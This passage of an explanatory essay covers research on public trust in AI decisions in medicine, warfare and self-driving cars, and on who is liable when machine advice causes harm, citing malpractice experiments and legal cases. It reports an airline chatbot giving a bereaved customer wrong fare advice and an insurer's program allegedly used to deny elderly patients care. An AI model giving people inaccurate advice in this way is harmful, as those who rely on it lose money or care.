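A successful outcome only partly offset people's objection to a computer making the decision. In another experiment, with 485 recruits, Bigman and Gray varied whether an officer or a computer decided on the missile strike and whether the strike succeeded. Ratings were 1.63 points lower on average when the computer decided, and 0.71 points lower when the strike failed. Participants thought the computer had less ability to reason than the officer and almost no ability to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of their objection.

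In the experiment most relevant to advisory AI, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery. Sixty-four chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and four the computer alone. Bigman and Gray urged caution about this small study. Participants also weren't told how accurate the computer was or how often doctors follow bad advice. Those who chose the advised doctor may have assumed that the doctor would check the computer's advice well, which doctors often fail to do.

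Later research suggests that people accept a machine's help with facts more readily than its moral advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments from 2025 with 2,604 participants. People distrusted AI advisers on ethical questions, especially advisers that favoured the greatest total good. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the machine was useful for intelligence but not for advice.

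In the driving experiment, participants rated who should make life-and-death choices, not whether they would ride in the car. Few journeys involve such a choice, and a car must brake or swerve too quickly for anyone to approve the action first. One expert interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), a study of views on automated vehicles and killing, suggested that a person could approve either the act or the rule behind it. For an emergency stop, the only practical option is to approve the rule in advance.

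### Medical AI with and without a doctor

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found a similar preference for human decisions in medicine. Across ten studies, people were less willing to use medical care from AI than equivalent care from a human. The main reason was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

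Better performance can outweigh this resistance to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the studies, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Average ratings were between 4.6 and 5.3 when the AI was somewhat more accurate than the human, and between 5.5 and 6.0 when it was much more accurate. Accuracy explained two to three times as much of the variation in ratings as whether the provider was human.

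Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In another of their studies, people weighed the type of provider against accuracy and price, and the type mattered slightly more than accuracy. But accuracy varied only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range could have made it matter more than the type of provider. Both sides agree that people will choose a machine that is sufficiently better.

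Newer experiments cast doubt on the finding that a doctor's involvement removes resistance to medical AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read identical advice with different labels. They rated advice labelled "AI" or "human + AI" as less reliable and less empathetic than advice labelled as a doctor's.

How the doctor uses AI may explain some of the difference. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. On a seven-point scale, their average trust in the decision was 5.28 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The participants' average age was about 25, and most were women.

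A second experiment, with 570 people, varied whether the doctor made her own assessment before looking at the AI's output. When she looked at the images and the output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting alone. When she judged first, the gap was about 0.2 points and not significant. Many participants volunteered the explanation that a wrong suggestion might bias the doctor. This worry is consistent with the evidence on automation bias, although judging first has not reliably improved radiologists' accuracy.

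### How much the doctor's presence is worth

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues measured how people trade one safeguard against another. They showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI would diagnose a rash, and asked them to choose one visit from each pair. Six features of the visits varied at random. Each figure below is the average amount by which a feature changed the chance that someone chose a visit.

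| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
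| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

Performance seems to matter most only when the comparison includes AI systems worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly buy. Improving an AI from matching a general practitioner to beating a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present. Patients in this experiment would therefore give up a good deal of accuracy to keep a person in the room. But the experiment described the clinician only as "present", so some respondents may have wanted reassurance more than a check on the AI.

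Hospital patients also tend to prefer that AI advise and a physician decide. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate, 72.9% wanted both to take part and the physician to decide. Another 13.6% wanted them to have equal authority, 6.6% wanted physicians alone and 4.4% wanted AI alone. The hospitals surveyed whichever patients were available, so these figures are not national averages.

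Seventy per cent of the patients who answered also preferred AI whose reasoning they could follow, even if it was less accurate. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), patients considered AI useful but most opposed its autonomous use. The average score for autonomous use was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (opposing AI) to 5 (favouring it).

These surveys are good evidence that patients like advisory AI, but we can learn little from them about whether it protects patients, because most patients have no way of knowing how often their doctor catches an AI's mistakes.

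### How safe automated cars must be

Researchers have tried to quantify how safe people require cars to be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Respondents considered a stated risk of death in either a human-driven or a self-driving car. The possible answers were never accept, hard to accept, easy to accept and fully accept, according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018).

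Liu and colleagues then fitted a curve for each kind of car, relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. The horizontal distance between the curves suggests that a self-driving car must be four to five times as safe as a human-driven one for the same share of people to accept it. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* converts this to about three to five deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with a global road death rate of 17.4.

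That well-known result is the less strict of the study's two standards. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than it is now before they would readily accept it. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their single survey "not conclusive" and said they wanted to repeat it in other countries.

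Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) studied the reasons for such demands in three experiments with 4,566 participants. They identified a general distrust of algorithms and the "better-than-average effect", people's tendency to overrate their own abilities. A driver who believes she has half the average risk of a crash would see no safety gain in a car that is twice as safe as the average driver.

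Sober, attentive drivers are right to demand that a self-driving car be safer than the average driver before they let it drive, because that average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their phones. Their demand makes less sense as a rule for everyone, because it would also keep the car from replacing drunk drivers.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that high safety demands could lead to many avoidable deaths. Their model compared putting automated cars on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, waiting never saved lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release saved some lives at once and helped the technology spread and improve sooner.

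As a simplified example of the argument, suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year and automated cars take over a fifth of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 over ten years. A country that waits those ten years for cars that are 90% safer saves nobody in the meantime. If both countries then have equally good cars, the one that waited never offsets its 8,000 extra deaths.

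The benefit of early release depends on how the public reacts. Once the cars are 90% safer, they save 7,200 lives a year. If early crashes provoke a ban that keeps these safer cars off the road for a little over 13 months, the whole benefit of early release is lost. A planner therefore has to take public distrust into account, even if she thinks it irrational.

It is also hard to tell whether a new self-driving car is 10% safer, because deaths are too rare to measure over the distances a company can drive before launch. Koopman and Wu (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank the governance of deployment, including who decides that a car is safe enough and on what data, as the leading ethical issue. A company that would profit from an early launch has a reason to interpret weak data favourably.

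Risk can also shift from one group to another even when the average falls. If human drivers would have killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars kill 60 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total deaths fall by 10% but pedestrian deaths rise by half. The pedestrians could reasonably object, particularly as they did not choose the cars.

These objections support releasing cars in small numbers and in limited places, with public reporting of injuries to people outside the car as well as inside it, rather than waiting for near-perfection. This approach saves fewer lives at first than Kalra and Groves hoped, but it lets engineers learn from real traffic and limits the harm if the company's safety estimate is wrong.

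### Attitudes, use and permission

Survey results, levels of use and regulators' decisions measure different things and often conflict. Advocates sometimes cite a favourable result on one of them as proof that society accepts a risk.

In a survey of American drivers by the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025, 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Waymo's robotaxis nevertheless carry passengers in several American cities, since a taxi company needs only the minority who are willing to ride. The passengers' choice doesn't show whether the pedestrians and other drivers around them accept the cars.

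People may also reject technology that regulators allow. Few German drivers bought Level 3 systems, though the price and low top speed, rather than fear of the technology, could explain that. In medicine, people may go along with AI that they dislike. In Schaffernak and colleagues' first experiment, an AI-suggested diagnosis reduced participants' trust in the decision but did not significantly reduce their willingness to follow it.

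Few surveys compare highways with city streets. AAA and Liu and colleagues asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so their results cannot show whether the public shares regulators' early preference for highways. The research on dread and control could support either answer. Highways put fewer bystanders at risk, but a passenger may be more frightened of a mistake at 130 km/h than at 30 km/h.

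### How Cruise lost its permission

In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

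California's DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened and had not mentioned the dragging aloud, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

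On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the vehicles were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic losses. One reason is that people treat an accident as a sign of what else may go wrong. A single injury hardly changes a fleet's crash rate, but the Cruise accident exposed a dangerous fault, because a human driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have driven on. Cruise's incomplete disclosure also gave officials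 reason to doubt its other safety claims. Regulators depend heavily on such claims because the company holds most of the data.

The DMV cited both the crash and the disclosure, so it is unclear from this case whether either would have been enough alone. In 2026 it barred Waymo only from freeways, but Waymo's cars had hurt nobody when they entered closed lanes that November, and the company had disclosed earlier entries in a public recall.

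## Who answers when machine advice is followed and causes harm

A regulator that suspends a permit, as California did with Cruise, may prevent further accidents but pays nothing to the person already hurt, who has to bring a claim for compensation. When a machine only gives advice, there are at least three possible defendants: the person who followed the advice, the institution that supplied the machine and the company that made it.

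In an example adapted from *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard treatment is 15 milligrams of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but the hospital's AI program recommends 75 (Dai and Singh, 2021, give both doses). The doctor accepts the recommendation. Her patient, who weighs 60 kilograms, receives 4,500 milligrams instead of 900 and suffers lasting harm.

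### The doctor

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that four things are each more likely than not: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the breach caused an injury, and a court can award damages for that injury. All doctors owe their patients this duty, so the argument is usually about breach and cause.

A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do with the resources available. Expert witnesses tell the court what that standard requires. The law usually protects a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of her colleagues.

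Almost no court had considered how this would apply to AI advice when Price and colleagues worked it out. The result depends on whether the advice was standard, whether it was correct for the patient and whether the doctor followed it. The eight possible combinations are shown here, with the two doses in milligrams per kilogram.

| Program recommends | Patient needs | Doctor gives | Patient harmed? | Doctor probably liable? |
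|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | No | No |
| 15 | 15 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | 75 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 15 | 75 | 75 | No | No |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | No | No |
| 75 | 75 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 75 | 15 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 75 | 15 | 15 | No | No |

The doctor in the example is in the seventh row and would probably be liable. In both rows where the doctor is liable, she gave a nonstandard dose that harmed the patient. The program's recommendation does not affect her liability. On this reading of the law, a doctor is not protected by following a machine's advice, and she takes no legal risk by giving standard care instead, even when the machine was right.

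That makes AI safest for her as a second opinion that confirms what she already meant to do, as Price and colleagues point out in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Using it only this way wastes much of the value of a program that can identify the unusual patient who needs a different dose.

The standard of care can change with doctors' habits. If most cancer specialists came to rely on such programs, a doctor could defend the high dose by showing that her colleagues would have accepted it too. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding a doctor liable for rejecting its advice. Even if courts accepted that defence, a competent doctor would have to notice some errors, and a dose five times the usual one should make her check it.

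### The hospital

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital answers for her negligence. But many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for their negligence, the patient may have to show that it presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. Courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before they join the staff and periodically afterwards, and a patient could argue that a hospital should check a program the same way. Her case would be stronger if the hospital had never tested the program on its own patients' records or had ignored earlier reports of overdoses. Poor maintenance could also be grounds for a claim. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that a hospital had failed to update a surgical microscope's software.

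Courts have been wary of requiring hospitals to investigate the products they use. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed jaw implant that a doctor had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital should have looked into the implant's safety, but said such a duty would be unwise if it merely repeated the FDA's work at greater cost. That objection is weaker for AI because the FDA never reviews some advisory programs, and a program that works well in one hospital may work badly in another, so a hospital's own tests can reveal something new.

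Price and Cohen, in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries anywhere in their systems, because hospitals can adapt and monitor the software. If a developer kept the necessary information secret, liability would shift to the developer. Holding hospitals liable would spare patients from working out who in the hospital made the mistake. It could be hard on small hospitals, which may have the information but nobody able to analyse it.

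Moving liability to a hospital can also discourage it from buying a safer program. Suppose doctors, hospital and developer each pay for a third of all injuries, and a new program leads courts to transfer the doctors' share to the hospital. The hospital now pays for two-thirds, so it saves money only if the program cuts injuries by more than half. If the program prevented 40% of injuries, the hospital's costs would rise even though patients would be safer.

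### The developer

The patient could sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it built or tested the program carelessly. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that fails to keep its test data separate from its training data, which makes the system look more accurate than it is.

The patient could also bring a product liability claim. Since the 1960s American courts have held makers liable for harm from defective products, even if the makers took every care. A product can be defective in its design, its manufacture, or its instructions and warnings. The patient might argue that a sensible design would have blocked any dose above a fixed maximum, or that the maker should have warned doctors that it had trained the program on few patients like her.

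In practice she would face several obstacles. Many courts have treated medical software as a service that helps a doctor decide, not as a product. Most states also require a patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is hard if she cannot find out how the program reached its answer. And if the program went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review, federal law will probably block state claims about its safety. Few AI devices have had that review. Most reached the market through a lighter procedure that is based on similarity to an existing device and gives makers much less protection.

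In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. They found that patients struggled to make their case unless they could identify a specific defect. Showing that the software had produced an error was not enough. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the patient's side claimed that a confusing screen in a drug-ordering program had led doctors to believe wrongly that they had scheduled medication, and the court upheld the claim.

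*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is closer to the cancer example. Doctors used a heart-screening program that wrongly classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have examined the program's output critically or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision. The developer also did not count as a health care provider under state law.

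*Sampson* shows how human approval can protect the company that sells the advice. A doctor's final say is supposed to prevent mistakes, but here it also helped shield the developer from liability for one, whether or not the doctors were well placed to catch it. Other courts have let negligence claims against developers proceed, so *Sampson* is not a general rule. There is still little case law on how to divide responsibility when AI contributes to an injury, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

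### Who pays under the contract

Contracts between the hospital and the developer may move the cost again. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose the patient wins $1 million from the hospital. If the developer has promised to pay for errors in the program's output, up to $250,000, the hospital pays the remaining $750,000. If the hospital has instead promised to cover every claim arising from medical use, it pays the full $1 million, and it would have to reimburse the developer if the patient had sued the developer and won.

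Mello and Guha advise hospitals to seek contracts that make developers pay for errors in output and hospitals pay for misuse and poor installation. They thought hospitals could get these terms because many developers were competing for their business. But output errors and misuse can be hard to tell apart. In the cancer example, the developer would blame the doctor for accepting an extreme dose, and the hospital would blame the program for suggesting it.

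Professional bodies disagree about who should be liable. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports one set of recommendations that would hold clinicians, not AI makers, liable for medical errors, on the ground that professionals must check the accuracy of any tool they use. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose policies Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, would protect doctors who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a system's quality. It would also hold liable anyone who mandates AI in a way that prevents doctors from reducing the risk. The AMA represents doctors, but it is right that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risk and prevent the harm. Sometimes that would be the doctor, who is best placed to notice an error such as a fivefold dose.

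### Mock jurors and the cancer dose

Most of this is legal theory, but researchers have also tested how jurors, who often decide in American trials whether a doctor acted reasonably, might judge her. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to read one of four versions of the cancer case. The program recommended either 900 or 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished, nearly all for failing comprehension questions.

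Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German judges have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, where higher scores mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

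| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 900 mg | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 4,500 mg | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 900 mg | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4,500 mg | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Participants judged the doctor who accepted the high dose much more favourably than legal theory predicts. In the first experiment, they thought her slightly more reasonable than a doctor who had given the standard dose against the AI's advice, but that difference was not significant in any of the later groups. Both papers conclude that people consider whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. A doctor who gives nonstandard care against the AI's advice has the weakest defence. One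 who rejects nonstandard advice and gives standard care has no clear advantage over one who follows the advice.

Public attitudes may be changing. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. German doctors were the most lenient overall and rated accepting nonstandard advice about the same as accepting standard advice. This is surprising because doctors should know best how unusual the high dose was. However, these doctors came from only four academic hospitals and may have less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts German courts appoint.

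### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Bernstein and colleagues studied a case in which a doctor does not follow advice that turns out to be right. Their 2025 experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, had 1,334 participants, of whom 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each participant saw one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

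Two versions included error rates. In one, participants learned that 1% of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal. In the other, they learned that 50% of the abnormalities it flagged were false alarms. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
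| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI had missed the abnormality too, it made no significant difference. Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case and less in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic when they learn that it makes mistakes.

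Those error rates matter because jurors see an unrepresentative sample of a doctor's disagreements with the machine. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, half of them wrongly, and a radiologist rejects 40 of the flags. She is right about 38 of those patients, who are spared unnecessary treatment and have no reason to sue. The other two have an illness she missed, and if they sue, the jury will see a doctor who overruled a machine that was right.

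### A second reading

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same research group then tested whether a different working routine would protect the radiologist. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In the case they read, the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

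In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she looked twice.

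The double reading brought the share close to the 56% found in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. However, the radiologist both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and either change might explain the result. It is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

Double reading can protect a doctor legally without making the diagnosis more accurate. The radiologist in the experiment made the same mistake in both versions, and radiologists who made their own assessment first have not reliably done better with AI. A hospital could therefore pay for the extra time double reading takes and find that it improves the doctor's position in court more than the patient's health.

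### The pressure to agree with the machine

These findings give a doctor a reason to go along with AI even when she doubts it. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too ...". When radiologists accept a false flag, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of needless tests, and everyone pays more for health care. If a patient has had a stroke, wrongly accepting a flag for bleeding could also lead doctors to withhold a drug that dissolves clots.

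In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

If doctors face greater legal risk when they disagree with the machine, they will catch fewer of its errors, though they will also make fewer wrong overrides. The pressure to agree does the most harm when the doctor has relevant information that the program lacks.

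The experiments measure this pressure only roughly. Participants read short written cases and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they reach a verdict. If 12 jurors resembled the double-reading group, six or seven would start on the patient's side and the rest on the doctor's, and nobody can tell from a survey which side would persuade the other. The questions concerned only breach, but a real patient must also prove what caused her injury. Most malpractice claims settle, though the experiments may still affect settlements, because lawyers on both sides bargain over what they think a jury would do.

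### A developer that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the autonomous diabetic retinopathy test IDx-DR, took a different approach from HeartWise. It advertises that it assumes liability for how its AI performs, and it carries malpractice insurance for the system. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, argued in Robeznieks, *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, that doctors are rightly liable for their own medical decisions, but that a primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR has handed the decision to the AI, so the AI's creator should be liable.

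AMA policy applies the same rule to all autonomous medical AI. The AMA considers developers best placed to manage the risk of a wrong diagnosis and says they must accept liability for it, through insurance and in their agreements with users. The case for this is strong because a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot check the result. Liability also gives developers a reason to test carefully and insurers a reason to ask for the evidence.

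The promise is limited to the algorithm's performance, so it might not help a patient whose clinic used the test during pregnancy, against the instructions, or never told her she needed an eye specialist. A test that works exactly as authorised will still clear some patients who are ill, so not every missed case is a defect. Whether one of those patients could recover damages would depend on the company's terms and on how a court defined the fault. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, the company involved had insurance, but its terms of service limited what patients could claim.

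If developers must answer for autonomous systems but can leave the blame with doctors when a system only advises, they have a financial reason to call their products advisory. Adding a doctor's signature could then cost a company less than making the program safer. Courts can discourage this by asking what the doctor could realistically have checked, rather than relying on the licence.

### Advice from chatbots, risk scores and insurers

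Outside medicine, the person harmed by a machine's advice is sometimes the one who followed it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel, a rule given on another page of its website, and it refused to pay.

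In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. The chatbot had advised the customer directly, without a professional as intermediary, so the company had nobody else to blame. The ruling does not bind other courts.

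In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the program's advice went to a judge, not directly to the person it affected. The judge, in Wisconsin, sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine a sentence, and that reports containing them must include written warnings about their limits.

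*Loomis* was a criminal appeal, so nobody claimed damages from the software company. The ruling depends on the judge's ability to treat a score as one factor among several. A judge who has seen "high risk" may find it hard to know how much the score influenced her, and a defendant would find that influence even harder to prove. The warnings may help, but in the flight experiments, training about automation bias reduced only some of the errors people made with a machine.

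The parties in a class action against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, also dispute how far a person really decides. Patients and their families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. They claim the company used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions.

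The complaint alleges an error rate of 90%, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, which are far too few to show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. Almost nobody outside the company would be checking the denials.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, since the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the program or the medical directors had actually made the decisions. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy against using autonomous or partly autonomous AI as a substitute for a doctor's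 review of coverage, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone furthest in looking past a person's formal role in a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders. EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan when the score is too low.

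The EU court ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the scoring agency could deny having made a decision. Under this test, whether advice counts as a decision depends on how people use it. The ruling gives people rights to information and human review rather than compensation for harm such as a wrong dose, but the same reasoning would fit a hospital whose doctors accept 99% of a program's recommendations.

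### New European rules for software

The EU is also changing who pays for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it online. American courts still differ on whether software is a product.

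If a company began selling the cancer program in Germany after that date, the injured patient would not have to prove that the company had been careless. She would still have to prove that the program was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its role in the injury, and she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

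A developer could not repeat HeartWise's success with a licence that gives doctors the final decision. The directive forbids contracts that limit a maker's liability to the injured person. It also prevents the maker from paying less because somebody else contributed to the harm, so the doctor's failure to notice the dose would not reduce the patient's claim. The developer could still seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

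The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare or a refused loan. It also excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU court ruled that inaccurate advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A dosing program is clearly software, but a developer may argue that its recommendation is only information, and courts will have to decide how to separate the two.

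Claims against the doctor or hospital will still depend on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that EU law also does not adjust liability to the level of autonomy that a maker declares for a medical system.

The EU's AI Act, which governs safety rather than compensation, requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The Act also requires measures to keep that person aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

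A breach of these duties could help an injured patient's case, because the new directive requires courts to presume a defect when a product fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The maker of a program that gave doctors no practical way to check its doses might therefore be liable, even though a doctor had signed each order.

That help will come later than first planned. The AI Act originally set its high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed moving the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The liability rules for software will therefore start before most of the oversight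 duties that could help a patient use them.

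## Who answers for a crash, the driver or the manufacturer

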